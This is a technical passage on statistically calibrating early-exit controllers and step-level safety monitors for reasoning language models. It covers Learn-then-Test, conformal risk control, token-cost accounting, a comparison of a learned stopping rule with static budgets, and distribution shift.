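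A threshold tuned for another goal can exceed the error limit more often. In tests of *CARE* (2026), a safety check for medical summaries, thresholds chosen for the best F1 score led to risk above a 15% limit in 22 of 30 settings.

A controller also has many chances to fire wrongly on each question, so the operator should run it from start to finish on each calibration question and record one result per question. In *Online Reasoning Calibration*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) apply this principle to a probe that keeps updating itself during the trace, and calibrate the whole procedure, including the updates.

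### Learn-then-Test, step by step

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, turn the choice of a threshold into a series of statistical tests. Each test starts from the assumption that the threshold is unsafe, and the calibration questions must provide strong evidence against this. For early exit, the procedure runs as follows:

1. Define the loss. A question counts as 1 if full reasoning answers it correctly and the controlled run does not, and as 0 otherwise. The average of this loss is the lost-correct risk, and accuracy cannot fall by more than that.
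2. Choose the risk target α and the error level δ. With both at 5%, the operator accepts a 5% chance of certifying a rule that loses more than 5% of questions.
3. List the candidate thresholds from cautious to aggressive before looking at the calibration results.
4. Run every candidate on the n calibration questions and count the questions it loses, k.
5. Compute the p-value, which is the probability of losing so few questions if the true risk were exactly α:

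   p = Pr[ Binomial(n, α) ≤ k ]

6. Go through the list in order. Certify each threshold with p ≤ δ, and stop at the first one that fails.
7. Use the most aggressive threshold that passed. If none did, let the model reason to the end.

With 99 questions and a 5% target, the probability of no losses is 0.95⁹⁹, or 0.006. The probability of exactly one is 0.032, so a rule that loses one question has a p-value of 0.039 and passes. A second loss raises the p-value to 0.12, and the rule fails.

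The table applies this to five confidence thresholds, with invented losses and savings.

| Threshold | Questions lost | p-value | Result | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0 | 0.006 | Certified | 8% |
| 0.97 | 1 | 0.039 | Certified and used | 15% |
| 0.95 | 2 | 0.12 | Fails, so testing stops | 22% |
| 0.93 | 1 | 0.039 | Not tested | 27% |
| 0.90 | 4 | 0.44 | Not tested | 33% |

An operator tuning by eye would have chosen 0.90 and saved more than twice as many tokens, but without good evidence that the risk is below 5%. The 0.93 threshold lost fewer questions than 0.95, which can happen when the model is stopped at a correct answer that it would otherwise have abandoned for a while. The 0.93 threshold would have passed on its own, but the operator cannot go back and select it.

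Every test can use the full 5% error level because the procedure stops at the first failure. It can certify an unsafe threshold only if it wrongly passes the first unsafe one on the list, which has at most a 5% chance of happening. The alternative is the Bonferroni correction, which tests every threshold regardless of order but divides δ by the number of thresholds. With 99 questions and more than eight thresholds, even a rule that lost nothing would fail under this correction.

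The guarantee holds for any testing order the operator fixes in advance, but a bad order may stop the testing early. Dong and colleagues take 101 thresholds from the scores on separate training questions, so the calibration answers cannot influence the list.

### What more labels buy

A good rule is more likely to pass with a larger calibration set. The last column below shows the chance that a rule with a true risk of 2% passes, again with a 5% target and 95% confidence.

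| Calibration questions | Losses allowed | p-value | Share of questions | Chance that the 2% rule passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | 0 | 0.048 | 0% | 30% |
| 99 | 1 | 0.039 | 1.0% | 41% |
| 250 | 6 | 0.031 | 2.4% | 76% |
| 500 | 16 | 0.034 | 3.2% | 97% |

With fewer than 59 questions, no threshold can pass. With 99, the operator will reject this acceptable rule more than half the time, and a stricter error level makes rejection more likely. On GPQA Diamond, where Dong and colleagues had 99 calibration questions, a learned stopping rule for Qwen3-32B saved 19.2% of the tokens when they certified it alone. When they also certified static budgets and used the calibration data to choose between the two, each family of rules had to pass at an error level of 2.5%. A single loss makes a rule fail at that level, and the saving fell to 7.6%.

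The caution also leaves some of the permitted risk unused. In Dong and colleagues' experiments with a 5% target, the rules lost an average of at most 3.6% of the test questions.

### Bounding the expected risk instead

Conformal risk control needs fewer labels because it gives a weaker guarantee. It selects the most aggressive threshold that satisfies

(k + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

which amounts to adding one imaginary question that the rule loses. With 99 questions and a 5% target, the rule may lose four questions instead of one. With 500, it may lose 24 instead of 16.

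Suppose many operators each collect their own 99 questions. Conformal risk control keeps their true risks at or below 5% on average, but some operators may be running at 7% without knowing it. Learn-then-Test gives each operator at least a 95% chance of a true risk of 5% or less. *SCP-NL2TL* (2026), which uses conformal risk control in translating sentences into formal logic, notes that individual results may exceed the target and that the target cannot be lower than 1/(n + 1) for n examples, which is 1% for 99 examples.

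Tuning by eye would also have allowed four losses out of 99. The correction is small because tuning by eye is nearly right on average when there is a single threshold and the loss can only grow as the threshold becomes more aggressive. Wang and colleagues found that it can still fail in individual runs. Conformal risk control relies on the loss growing in this way, but the lost-correct loss does not always do so, as the thresholds of 0.95 and 0.93 illustrate. Learn-then-Test has no such requirement, so it suits early exit better.

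### Certifying a stopping probe

Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Thought calibration*, used Learn-then-Test to set the threshold of a linear probe that ends the reasoning. The probe reads the average hidden state of each reasoning step, and the software smooths its output over ten steps. They tried three training targets:

- the current answer is correct;
- the current answer matches the one after full reasoning;
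- the current step proposes an answer but adds nothing new.

What the loss counts as an error affects whether any threshold can be safe. If it counts every wrong answer, a model that fails on many questions exceeds the risk target even when it reasons to the end, so the list of thresholds may have no safe starting point. Counting only disagreement with the final answer avoids this problem, because full reasoning then has zero loss by definition. In the experiments, the probe trained on correctness was overconfident, while the other two probes were well calibrated at strict targets.

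Wu and colleagues trained the probes on 500 mathematics and science questions, calibrated them on 450 and tested them on 50 from the same collection. With three open-weight models of 32 to 70 billion parameters, the probes cut up to 60% of the reasoning tokens with little effect on accuracy. But 50 questions are too few to check the bound, because a rule with a 5% risk would fail on about two or three of them, and a rule with twice that risk could easily fail on the same number.

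The saving was at most 20% on AIME 2024, GPQA Diamond and MATH-500, whose questions differ from those used for calibration. On MATH-500, the probe only matched a fixed token limit. The probe trained on agreement with the final answer generally kept its error rate below the target on these benchmarks too, but the theoretical guarantee doesn't cover questions that differ from the calibration set.

The method's p-value formula, as printed, uses the error level where the risk target belongs. Zhou and colleagues, who include some of the same authors, later give the correct formula. The binomial formula is exact only for losses of 0 or 1, but the loss here includes the probe's output and so can be a fraction. Angelopoulos and colleagues provide a slightly more cautious formula for fractional losses.

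### A second threshold for giving up

A stopping probe saves little on questions where its score never gets high enough. Wang and colleagues therefore use two thresholds. The reasoning ends with an answer when the signal rises above the upper one, and the controller gives up when the signal falls below the lower one. A fixed lower threshold would end the reasoning only when the model's confidence fell, so theirs rises with the number of tokens:

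lower threshold = l + (u − l) / (1 + exp(−c · (ω − s · B)))

Here ω is the number of tokens used so far and B is the budget. The threshold rises from about l to about u, c sets how steeply it rises, and s sets the midpoint of the rise. With l = 0, u = 0.9 and s = 0.5, the model needs a confidence above 0.45 when it has used half of its budget, and more after that.

The loss for the upper threshold is 1 if the model stops on a wrong answer, even if full reasoning would also have been wrong. The loss for the lower threshold is the share of steps, from the current one onward, at which the answer would have been correct. Suppose a trace has ten steps, the controller gives up at step 6, and the answer would have been correct at steps 9 and 10. The loss is 2/5, although full reasoning would have solved the problem. A controller that meets a 5% limit on this loss can therefore give up on more than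 5% of questions that the model would have answered correctly, particularly those it solves late.

The lower threshold helps more when more of the questions are unsolvable. Wang and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B on different mixes of AIME and GPQA problems. When three-quarters of the problems were solvable, the upper threshold provided most of the saving. When at least half were unsolvable, confidence in many traces never reached the upper threshold, and those traces ran to the limit unless the lower threshold stopped them.

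They also compared stopping signals, including answer confidence, the entropy signal EAT and a plain token count, and found that no signal was the most efficient at every risk level. Their procedure therefore calibrates several signals and keeps the one that wastes the least reasoning at the chosen risk level. For Qwen3-8B, the best signal was consistently a probe on the hidden states. However, they trained this probe on AIME problems from 1983 to 2024 and list their AIME data as covering 1983 to 2025, so the overlap may have given the probe an unfair advantage.

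To account for the small sample, Wang and colleagues add a margin to the measured risk:

measured risk + √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) ) ≤ target

With this margin, the risk on the test questions stayed below the target. But at 95% confidence and with 50 examples, the margin is 17 percentage points, so no target below 17% can pass. Certifying a 5% target would take 600 questions with no errors, compared with 59 for the binomial test. The binomial test is therefore the better choice for an operator with few labels when the loss is always 0 or 1.

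The guarantee also has gaps, which Wang and colleagues acknowledge. They assume that both risks change steadily with their thresholds, and they don't correct for trying several signals. They also set the upper threshold before the lower one, which can break the first bound. If 5 of 100 answers are wrong, and the lower threshold then removes one wrong answer and 38 correct ones, the error rate rises from 5% to 6.6% (4 of 61).

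### Bounding false alarms

The same calibration works for controllers that check for bad output. In *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) use a verifier, a separate model that scores each step for correctness or safety. Their monitor raises an alarm the first time a score falls below the threshold. *A Simpler Method to Monitor Models*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, calls this monitor CRC Monitor, after conformal risk control.

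To bound false alarms, the operator needs calibration responses that are correct or safe. As in the maxwise rule of Xie and colleagues, only the most extreme score in each response matters, here the lowest. With 99 responses and a 5% target, the operator sets the threshold equal to the fifth-lowest of these 99 scores, so four of the responses fall below it and would have raised a false alarm.

Schirmer and colleagues compared the monitor with e-valuator, a more complex system that uses the whole history of scores. The DeepLearning.AI article gives approximate results for a false-alarm target of 20%. The last two columns show how far into the output correct alarms came on average.

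| Test | Detected, CRC Monitor | Detected, e-valuator | Alarm point, CRC Monitor | Alarm point, e-valuator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, Mistral-7B | 80% | 80% | 35% | 40% |
| MATH, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75% | 76% | 40% | 49% |
| FineHarm (harmful replies) | 99.5% | 99.5% | 14% | 14% |
| Anthropic Red Teaming (harmful conversations) | 32% | 54% | 26% | 55% |

The simple threshold did well on three of the four tests. Its early alarms on the red-teaming conversations are less impressive than they look, because each monitor's average alarm time includes only the conversations it caught, so a monitor that misses the subtle cases will tend to look fast.

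Schirmer and colleagues attribute the difference between the two safety tests to the verifiers. On FineHarm they used a verifier trained to judge unfinished text from that dataset, and on the red-teaming data they used Llama Guard, which had no such training. The false-alarm bound holds however poor the verifier is, but a useless score leads to a threshold that catches little. When they replaced the mathematics verifier with Mistral-7B's own token probabilities, the share of wrong solutions detected fell from over 90% to around 50%, at a false-alarm target of about 30%. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) cites similar evidence from monitors for AI agents, where a score that ranked cases well did not necessarily give usable alarms at low false-alarm rates.

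As with refusals, the share of alarms that are false depends on how common errors are. Claude Haiku 4.5 solves 90% of the MATH problems, so at these rates 1,000 of its solutions would produce 180 false alarms and 75 true ones. Mistral-7B solves only 26%, and 1,000 of its solutions would produce 52 false alarms and 592 true ones.

An operator who worries more about missed errors can bound their rate instead, by calibrating on wrong or harmful responses, but must then accept whatever false-alarm rate results. Even a 5% false-alarm rate would be far too high for a public product. For a limit of 0.05%, about the share of traffic that Anthropic's production system flags, conformal risk control needs at least 1,999 safe calibration responses with no false alarms, and Learn-then-Test at 95% confidence needs about 6,000.

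### What the guarantee covers

These guarantees require the calibration questions and later questions to be exchangeable, meaning that if they were shuffled together, nobody could tell from the data which ones were new. Learn-then-Test assumes independent draws from the same source, which satisfy this condition.

The bound applies to the average risk over questions drawn from the same distribution as the calibration set. It does not limit the risk on any one question, and the risk within a subgroup can be much higher than the average. Suppose 90% of the questions are easy and the controller loses 1% of them, while the other 10% are hard and it loses 35% of them. The overall risk is 4.4%, which meets a 5% target, but a user who asks only hard questions still loses more than a third of them.

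The operator can calibrate each group separately if the controller can tell the groups apart when a question arrives. For a 5% target, this takes at least 59 labelled questions per group, or 72 per group if the guarantee must hold for two groups at once with 95% confidence. Labels are likely to be scarcest for rare groups, which also affect the overall average least.

The certificate applies only to the exact procedure the operator tested. Moving the checkpoints or rewording the request for a provisional answer changes which questions the controller gets wrong, so the operator has to calibrate again. If a rule fails and the operator adjusts it until it passes on the same questions, those questions have become training data and the p-value is no longer valid.

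## Measuring whether a controller is worth its cost

Most papers on early exit report how many tokens a controller saves compared with full reasoning. That figure alone can't justify a controller, because a static budget also saves tokens and needs no trained rule. Dong and colleagues compared a static budget with a learned stopping rule in 15 combinations of model and benchmark, with the same limit on lost answers. The static budget saved 20.5% of the tokens on average and the learned rule saved 22.7%, although the learned rule did much better in some combinations and much worse in others.

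### Counting the answers a controller loses

A larger saving means little if it comes from more wrong answers, so a fair comparison holds the loss of correct answers constant. Dong and colleagues measure this loss by the lost-correct risk R, the share of all questions that full reasoning answers correctly but the controlled run does not.

A controller can also gain answers, by stopping at a correct one that the model would later have abandoned. If G is the share of questions gained in this way, then

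accuracy of full reasoning − accuracy of the controlled run = R − G

G cannot be negative, so accuracy falls by at most R.

Suppose a model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly with full reasoning. With the controller, it gets four of those 90 wrong and three of the other ten right. Accuracy falls by only one point, but the lost-correct risk counts all four users who get a wrong answer instead of a right one.

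To measure this risk, an operator has to let the model finish its reasoning on a sample of questions with known answers. The answers a service returns are not enough, because the controller prevents the model from writing the full answer.

### Counting the cost

A controller that asks for provisional answers generates extra tokens. It may also have to send the question and the reasoning so far to the model again, once for each request and once each time the reasoning resumes. For a controller that stops at checkpoint j, Dong and colleagues calculate the cost as

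cost = B_j + Σ ℓ_k + p · [ Σ (P + B_k) + Σ′ (P + B_k) ]

Here B_k is the number of reasoning tokens at checkpoint k, ℓ_k is the length of the provisional answer at that checkpoint, and P is the length of the prompt. The unmarked sums run over every checkpoint through j. The sum marked ′ omits checkpoint j because the reasoning does not resume after it. The price of one re-sent token relative to one generated token is p.

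If the server can branch from its cached computation, p is 0. It might be about 0.025 for a service that bills cached input at a discount, and about 0.25 for an interface without caching.

The example below uses a 100-token prompt, five-token provisional answers, and a full trace of 3,000 tokens. The controller checks every 500 tokens and stops at 2,000, which is also the static budget.

| Price p | Cost, controller | Saving, controller | Cost, static budget | Saving, static budget |
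|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,020 | 33% | 2,005 | 33% |
| 0.025 | 2,238 | 26% | 2,058 | 32% |
| 0.25 | 4,195 | −40% | 2,530 | 16% |

Both stop at the same point, but at the highest price the controller costs more than letting the model finish.

### A learned rule against a static budget

The learned rule, LearnStop, uses only the model's output. At up to 14 checkpoints, it computes eight features, including the number of tokens so far, the confidence and entropy of the provisional answer, how often the answer has repeated, and how many words such as "wait" the trace contains. A logistic regression applies the σ function of a linear probe to a weighted sum of these features, giving a probability that stopping is safe. LearnStop ends the reasoning when this probability exceeds a threshold.

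Dong and colleagues trained the rule on the same loss they certify, so a checkpoint counts as safe unless stopping there would lose a correct answer. They then used Learn-then-Test to certify thresholds and budget lengths at a 5% risk target, and kept the certified threshold and the certified budget length that used the least compute. They repeated this on 50 random splits of the questions into calibration and test halves.

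The table shows the average percentage of tokens saved when re-sending text is free, with the static budget first and LearnStop second. The last two models are distilled from DeepSeek-R1. AQuA is a set of multiple-choice math problems.

| Benchmark | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | R1-Distill-Llama-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 34.1 / 45.7 | 33.6 / 50.6 | 16.5 / 8.2 | 1.3 / 0.0 |
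| MATH-500 | 13.7 / 25.2 | 18.3 / 28.7 | 22.9 / 18.8 | 21.2 / 14.9 |
| MMLU-Pro | 31.1 / 26.0 | 33.4 / 19.2 | 24.2 / 19.8 | 30.2 / 23.9 |
| AQuA | 18.7 / 29.1 | not tested | not tested | not tested |
| GPQA Diamond | 4.0 / 11.0 | 4.7 / 19.2 | not tested | not tested |

LearnStop did best on free-form mathematics (GSM8K and MATH-500) with the two Qwen3 models, where it saved 10.4 to 17.0 points more than the static budget. Its accuracy there was 2.4 to 2.9 points lower than with full reasoning, and the static budget lost about as much. On MMLU-Pro, the static budget saved more than LearnStop with all four models, by up to 14.3 points.

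Some of these differences are less certain than others. When Dong and colleagues sampled new traces for GSM8K with Qwen3-32B, LearnStop kept a lead of 15.7 to 19.4 points. On MMLU-Pro with Qwen3-8B, LearnStop ranged from 5.2 points behind to 3.4 points ahead.

The two policies also used different amounts of the permitted risk. On GPQA Diamond with Qwen3-32B, LearnStop lost 1.8% of the questions and the static budget lost 1.0%. At equal measured risk, LearnStop's lead on that benchmark shrinks from 14.6 points to an estimated 3.7. Its lead on free-form mathematics with Qwen3 remains between 8.2 and 17.0 points.

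### Why neither is always better

The static budget does well when the model gets many questions wrong, because cutting those traces short cannot lower accuracy. On MMLU-Pro, full reasoning fails on 18–41% of questions, which account for 12.3 to 19.8 points of the static budget's saving and 8.0 to 16.2 points of LearnStop's. With Qwen3 on free-form mathematics, full reasoning fails on only 3–8% of questions.

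LearnStop does well when some answers settle much later than others. Models answer a similar share of questions wrongly on GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro (37–38%), but LearnStop saved more on GPQA Diamond. Among the GPQA Diamond questions that models answer correctly with full reasoning, one in ten reaches a stable answer only after 5,800 to 7,500 tokens, compared with 2,000 to 3,100 on MMLU-Pro with the same models. A static budget must be long enough for most of these late answers, while LearnStop can stop the other questions sooner.

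The classifier has to combine several signals to do this. Without the confidence features, its average saving on free-form mathematics with Qwen3 fell by 9.7 percentage points. With only the best single group of features, it saved 22.2%, less than the static budget's 24.9%. On MMLU-Pro, however, removing the confidence features increased the saving for every model.

The training label also affects the savings. When Dong and colleagues trained the same classifier to predict whether the provisional answer was correct, it saved 3.6 to 9.7 points less on free-form mathematics with Qwen3. Like a probe trained on correctness, this classifier tends to let the model continue on questions it will never solve. The correctness label saved more in three of the 15 combinations, so both labels are worth testing.

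### How the ranking changes

In eight of the 15 combinations, the better policy changed at least once as the risk target rose from 5% to 20%. With Qwen3-32B, LearnStop went from 14.6 points ahead to 3.6 points behind on GPQA Diamond, but from 14.3 points behind to 2.0 points ahead on MMLU-Pro.

The late answers probably explain the first of these changes. The model gets about 63% of the GPQA questions right, so the latest tenth of its correct answers is about 6% of all questions. Losing all of these would exceed a 5% limit but not a 10% limit, so a static budget can be much shorter under the 10% limit.

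The price of re-sending text, p, also changes the ranking. On free-form mathematics with Qwen3, LearnStop with 14 checkpoints lost its advantage once p reached 0.026 to 0.079. At p = 0.25, the static budget was better in every combination. Checking less often helps when p is high but reduces savings when p is low. At p = 0, using two checkpoints instead of 14 cut LearnStop's saving on GSM8K with Qwen3-32B from 50.6% to 23.7%.

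Since the better policy depends on all of this, Dong and colleagues suggest certifying both a static budget and LearnStop, then using the calibration questions to choose between them. At p = 0, this saved 23.7% on average. It came within 3.6 points of the better policy in 14 of the combinations, whereas always using the static budget fell up to 17.0 points short and always using LearnStop up to 14.3. The exception was GPQA Diamond with Qwen3-32B, which had only 99 calibration questions.

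For Qwen3-32B on GSM8K at p = 0, choosing among static budgets and four versions of LearnStop saved about 460 million generated tokens per million requests, compared with 315 million for the static budget alone.

### How many labelled questions a learned rule needs

Both policies need labelled questions for calibration, and LearnStop needs a separate set for training. Dong and colleagues normally trained it on 500 questions, or 348 for GPQA Diamond. When trained on 50, it kept 15.0 points of its 17.0-point lead on GSM8K with Qwen3-32B, but only 4.3 of 11.5 points on MATH-500 with Qwen3-8B. Across the seven combinations of model and benchmark where LearnStop led, training on 50 questions kept at least three-quarters of the lead in two and less than half in four.

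The extra savings offset the computation used to generate the training traces after 2,170 to 5,210 requests for the full set, or 330 to 1,480 for 50 questions. A busy service would reach these numbers quickly. But these figures exclude the work of finding the correct answers, which could easily cost more than the tokens if experts have to do it.

### From fewer tokens to faster responses

Generating fewer tokens should make responses faster, though this depends on the serving software. Dong and colleagues ran Qwen3-8B in vLLM, a widely used serving engine, on one GPU with 16 requests at a time. Each policy answered 167 questions per benchmark. The average response time fell in proportion to the number of generated tokens. On MATH-500, LearnStop took 80% as long as full reasoning, and the static budget 93%. On MMLU-Pro, LearnStop took 65% as long, and the static budget 60%.

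The averages hide who benefits. The table shows response times in seconds on MMLU-Pro:

| Policy | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Full reasoning | 31 | 139 |
| Static budget | 32 | 48 |
| LearnStop, 14 checkpoints | 21 | 63 |

The static budget made the slowest requests much faster but did not speed up a typical one. LearnStop shortened the typical response by a third, even though it saved fewer tokens overall. The static budget might therefore be better for a service that promises a maximum waiting time, and LearnStop for making most replies feel quicker.

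With the cache turned off, LearnStop's time per generated token on MATH-500 rose to only 1.04 times that of full reasoning, because a GPU processes existing text much faster than it generates new text. The price of re-sent text therefore mainly matters to operators who pay an outside provider for it.

Other groups have found that a controller can save tokens and still increase response time. According to Dong and colleagues, DEER's developers measured 27.9–40.1% lower response times, but *When Is Thinking Enough?* reports that DEER increased response time even though it shortened the output. The paper attributes part of the delay to an implementation that waits for every question in a batch to reach its checkpoint before evaluating any of them, although the stopping rule doesn't require this wait.

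Min, Vaccarino and colleagues (2026), in *Stop When Reasoning Converges*, also found DEER slower than full reasoning and blamed how often it prompts the model for an answer. Their controller, PUMA, uses a small model to detect reasoning steps that repeat earlier ones and prompts for an answer only at those steps. PUMA ran 1.40 and 1.28 times as fast as full reasoning on two models.

Averages can also hide very slow requests. *Mitigating Cognitive Inertia in Large Reasoning Models via Latent Spike Steering* (2026) reports that DEER's median response time in tests was 240 seconds, but that one request in 20 took longer than 1,356 seconds.

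### Reading hidden states or retraining the model

Dong and colleagues also tested HiddenStop, a linear probe on one layer of Qwen3-8B. When re-sent text was not counted, HiddenStop saved 14.1% on MATH-500, about the same as the static budget and much less than LearnStop. On MMLU-Pro, it saved 18.9%, less than both.

HiddenStop requests an answer only when it stops, which helps when each request takes a lot of compute. At p = 0.25, it saved 9.5% on MATH-500, while the static budget saved 7.1% and LearnStop saved nothing. The probe was weak and read only a single position, so we can't infer much from this result about how much a stronger probe could save.

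The alternative to a controller is to train the model to reason less. *AdaptThink* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to teach a model when to skip its reasoning. Dong and colleagues compared the released 7-billion-parameter AdaptThink model with certified policies applied to the original model, before that training. "Answers lost" is the share of questions that the original model got right and AdaptThink got wrong.

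| Benchmark | Accuracy, original model | Accuracy, AdaptThink | Answers lost | Tokens saved, AdaptThink | Tokens saved, best certified policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 89.0% | 90.4% | 4.5% | 36.4% | 19.6% |
| MATH-500 | 89.0% | 89.9% | 3.4% | 56.3% | 24.9% |
| MMLU-Pro | 57.7% | 56.7% | 9.5% | 19.6% | 28.5% |

On mathematics, retraining saved about twice as many tokens and slightly raised accuracy, but on MMLU-Pro it saved fewer tokens than a static budget. AdaptThink was trained only on mathematics, which may explain the difference.

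The MMLU-Pro row also shows that a small change in average accuracy can hide many changes on individual questions. AdaptThink lowered accuracy by one point, but 9.5% of the answers went from right to wrong and about 8.5% went from wrong to right. Some of this is chance, because a model that samples its words would not get exactly the same questions right if it ran twice. A controller that cuts an existing trace doesn't add this variation, so the 9.5% is not directly comparable with the 5% limit on the certified policies.

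*On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) makes a stronger case for retraining. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 62.4% accuracy with a limit of 8,192 tokens and 31.9% with a limit of 2,048. Versions trained to be brief used about 2,000 tokens and scored 61.0% and 62.3%. But the paper calls the 2,048-token limit a strawman, and 93.3% of the responses reached that limit. A static budget is a fair baseline only if the software prompts the model for an answer at the limit, because a response cut off mid-reasoning has no answer to score.

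### How to judge a published controller

An evaluation should first compare the controller with a static budget held to the same risk, choosing the budget's length from closely spaced options. When Dong and colleagues allowed only the 14 lengths at which LearnStop checks, the static budget saved up to 7.0 points less, which would have made LearnStop look better than it was. *Settle* (2026) compares its learned stopping with six token limits on MATH-500. Min and colleagues compare PUMA with brevity prompts and other stopping rules but not with a simple limit, so their average saving of 26.2% doesn't show how much more PUMA saves than a simple limit would.

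If a paper doesn't report lost answers, the next best comparison is at equal accuracy. The result can also depend on what counts as the model's full answer. On GSM8K with the two distilled models, LearnStop trailed the static budget when Dong and colleagues requested a bare answer at the end of the trace, but led when they used the response the model wrote by itself.

All of the overhead a controller adds should count towards the result. Min and colleagues included every generated token and found that DEER used about four times as many as full reasoning on GPQA Diamond with an 8-billion-parameter Nemotron model. Overcounting can also mislead. LearnStop saved 45.7% of tokens on GSM8K with Qwen3-8B when its provisional answers were counted at their measured length. When Dong and colleagues instead counted 48 tokens for each answer, the saving fell to 23.8%, less than the static budget saved.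 If the controller is a separate model, its own computation should be counted too.

Testing a controller at a single threshold gives one point on its curve of accuracy against tokens, and another method may be more accurate at other token counts. *Entropy After ‹/Think› for reasoning model early exiting* (2025) varies the thresholds and compares the area under each method's curve. The whole curve is more useful than the area, because an operator cares only about the part where the loss of accuracy is acceptable.

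Nguyen and colleagues combine accuracy and cost in a score called TITE:

TITE = (share of the possible accuracy gain achieved) × (tokens of an ideal policy ÷ tokens used)

The token ratio cannot exceed 1. The possible gain is the difference between answering without reasoning and the ideal policy, which uses an answer key to pick the shortest tested budget that gives a correct answer. On mathematics and science with gpt-oss-20b, DEER scored 0.381 and a rule that rarely stopped the model scored 0.191. But DEER's accuracy was five points below that of full reasoning, while the other rule lost no accuracy, so an operator with a strict limit on lost answers would reject DEER despite its higher score.

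The ideal policy is also too generous a standard because it counts lucky guesses as successes. If a model answered yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin at each of five budgets, the ideal policy would be right about 97% of the time.

The test must also be large enough for the difference it claims. If a controller loses a share R of the questions and gains a share G, the 95% margin of error on the change in accuracy is roughly

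1.96 · √( (R + G − (R − G)²) / n )

for n questions. For a controller that loses 3% and gains 1%, accuracy falls by two points, with these margins:

| Questions | Margin of error |
|---|---|
| 30 (one year of AIME) | ±7.1 points |
| 198 (GPQA Diamond) | ±2.8 points |
| 500 (MATH-500) | ±1.7 points |
| 1,319 (GSM8K) | ±1.1 points |

The loss can be distinguished from zero only on the last two of these benchmarks. The margins apply when both runs share the same trace up to the stopping point. They are wider when the traces are sampled separately, and repeating the test with new traces shows how much the result depends on chance.

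A controller that works on mathematics may fail on other tasks. Nguyen and colleagues tested ten methods and a combination of them on five models. The best TITE score for each model was between 0.207 and 0.406 on mathematics and science. On programming, the best score was below 0.15 for four of the five models. On questions about factual accuracy, several methods made Qwen3.5-4B less accurate than it was with no reasoning.

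Programming is difficult for these controllers partly because the answers are long. Solutions averaged around 600 tokens, and the first 20 were usually imports and function declarations, which are little help in judging whether the program works. Rules that compare complete answers require the model to generate a whole program at every checkpoint. In Min and colleagues' tests on LiveCodeBench, Dynasor used about three times as many tokens as full reasoning with one model and lowered accuracy from 51.8% to 43.0%. PUMA, which asks for answers less often, used 18–19% fewer tokens on two models and lost at most 1.5 points of accuracy, after its developers adjusted one threshold for code.

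## What happens when the questions or the model change

An operator calibrates a controller on one set of questions, with one model, and then runs it on whatever users send. The error bound holds only while new questions come from the same source as the calibration set. When the sources differ, which is called distribution shift, the controller may lose far more correct answers than the operator allowed. Token savings can rise at the same time, so the operator can't detect the problem by tracking savings.

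### Four kinds of change

| What changes | Assumption that fails | What the operator sees |
|---|---|---|
| The subject of the questions | A given score means the same chance of a safe stop | Savings look normal while more answers are lost, or the controller hardly ever stops the model |
| The length of the traces | Answers settle after about as many tokens as in calibration | With longer traces, large savings and many lost answers; with shorter ones, small savings |
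| The controlled model or its settings | Hidden states, probabilities and wording mean what they meant before | A sudden change in how often the controller stops the model |
| The share of questions beyond the model's ability | Reasoning usually ends in a settled, correct answer | More traces that run to the token limit, or more settled wrong answers |

Two methods described earlier worked less well when the subject changed. The uncertainty-word rules detected far fewer unanswerable questions in science than in mathematics, and the commitment-boundary probe lowered gpt-oss-20b's accuracy on logic puzzles by 11 points.

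Changing the controlled model affects probes most. A probe's weights are tied to particular directions in one model's hidden states, and those directions may represent something else after further training. A controller that reads only text depends less on the model, which may be why MetaCtrl saved about half of the tokens on three models that were not used in its training. Even with the same weights, a new system prompt or sampling temperature changes the traces, so the operator should treat either change like a change of model.

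Questions the model can't solve are easy to overlook because they can't count as lost, so they lower the lost-correct risk. Suppose a controller loses 5% of the questions the model can solve. If the solvable share falls from 90% to 50%, the lost-correct risk falls from 4.5% to 2.5%, while accuracy falls from 85.5% to 47.5%. A bound on all wrong answers, such as the one in Conformal Thinking, would no longer hold in this case.

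### Moving a controller to another benchmark

Dong and colleagues certified static budgets and LearnStop at a 5% risk target on one benchmark, then used them unchanged on another with the same model. Across 44 benchmark pairs from four models, static budgets and LearnStop each exceeded the target in 18.

The table shows the lost-correct risk for Qwen3-8B in percent, with the static budget first and LearnStop second. The benchmarks are ordered by average trace length, from about 1,500 tokens for GSM8K to about 6,800 for GPQA Diamond.

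| Calibrated on | Used on GSM8K | AQuA | MMLU-Pro | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 3.2 / 3.6 | 7.9 / 17.8 | 13.0 / 15.2 | 22.6 / 21.6 | 26.3 / 27.4 |
| AQuA | 0.4 / 1.1 | 2.1 / 2.5 | 2.8 / 3.4 | 5.5 / 9.3 | 9.3 / 6.6 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.5 / 1.5 | 2.8 / 1.6 | 3.1 / 3.1 | 6.0 / 8.2 | 9.8 / 5.3 |
| MATH-500 | 0.0 / 0.3 | 0.1 / 0.7 | 1.2 / 1.7 | 2.5 / 2.9 | 4.0 / 4.2 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.0 / 1.6 | 0.0 / 1.8 | 0.2 / 1.8 | 0.6 / 5.8 | 1.8 / 1.1 |

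Nearly all the failures are in the upper right, where a controller calibrated on short traces is applied to longer ones. Across all four models, the static budget failed in 17 of these 22 pairs and LearnStop in 16. When the controllers were calibrated on longer traces and applied to shorter ones, the static budget failed in one pair and LearnStop in two. Subject seems to matter less than length, since GSM8K and MATH-500 are both mathematics.

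LearnStop failed just as often as a fixed limit even though it reads signals from each question, possibly because two of its eight features only record how far the trace has run. A classifier trained on GSM8K learns that most answers are safe after a few hundred tokens, which is false for competition problems.

The worst failures came from static budgets calibrated on GSM8K. All 11 exceeded the target elsewhere, with losses between 7.9% and 50.8%. The other seven static-budget failures had losses between 5.5% and 11.8%. These milder cases are probably a better guide to ordinary use, because few services switch from grade-school arithmetic to graduate science, and Dong and colleagues note that most drift in real traffic is smaller than a move between benchmarks.

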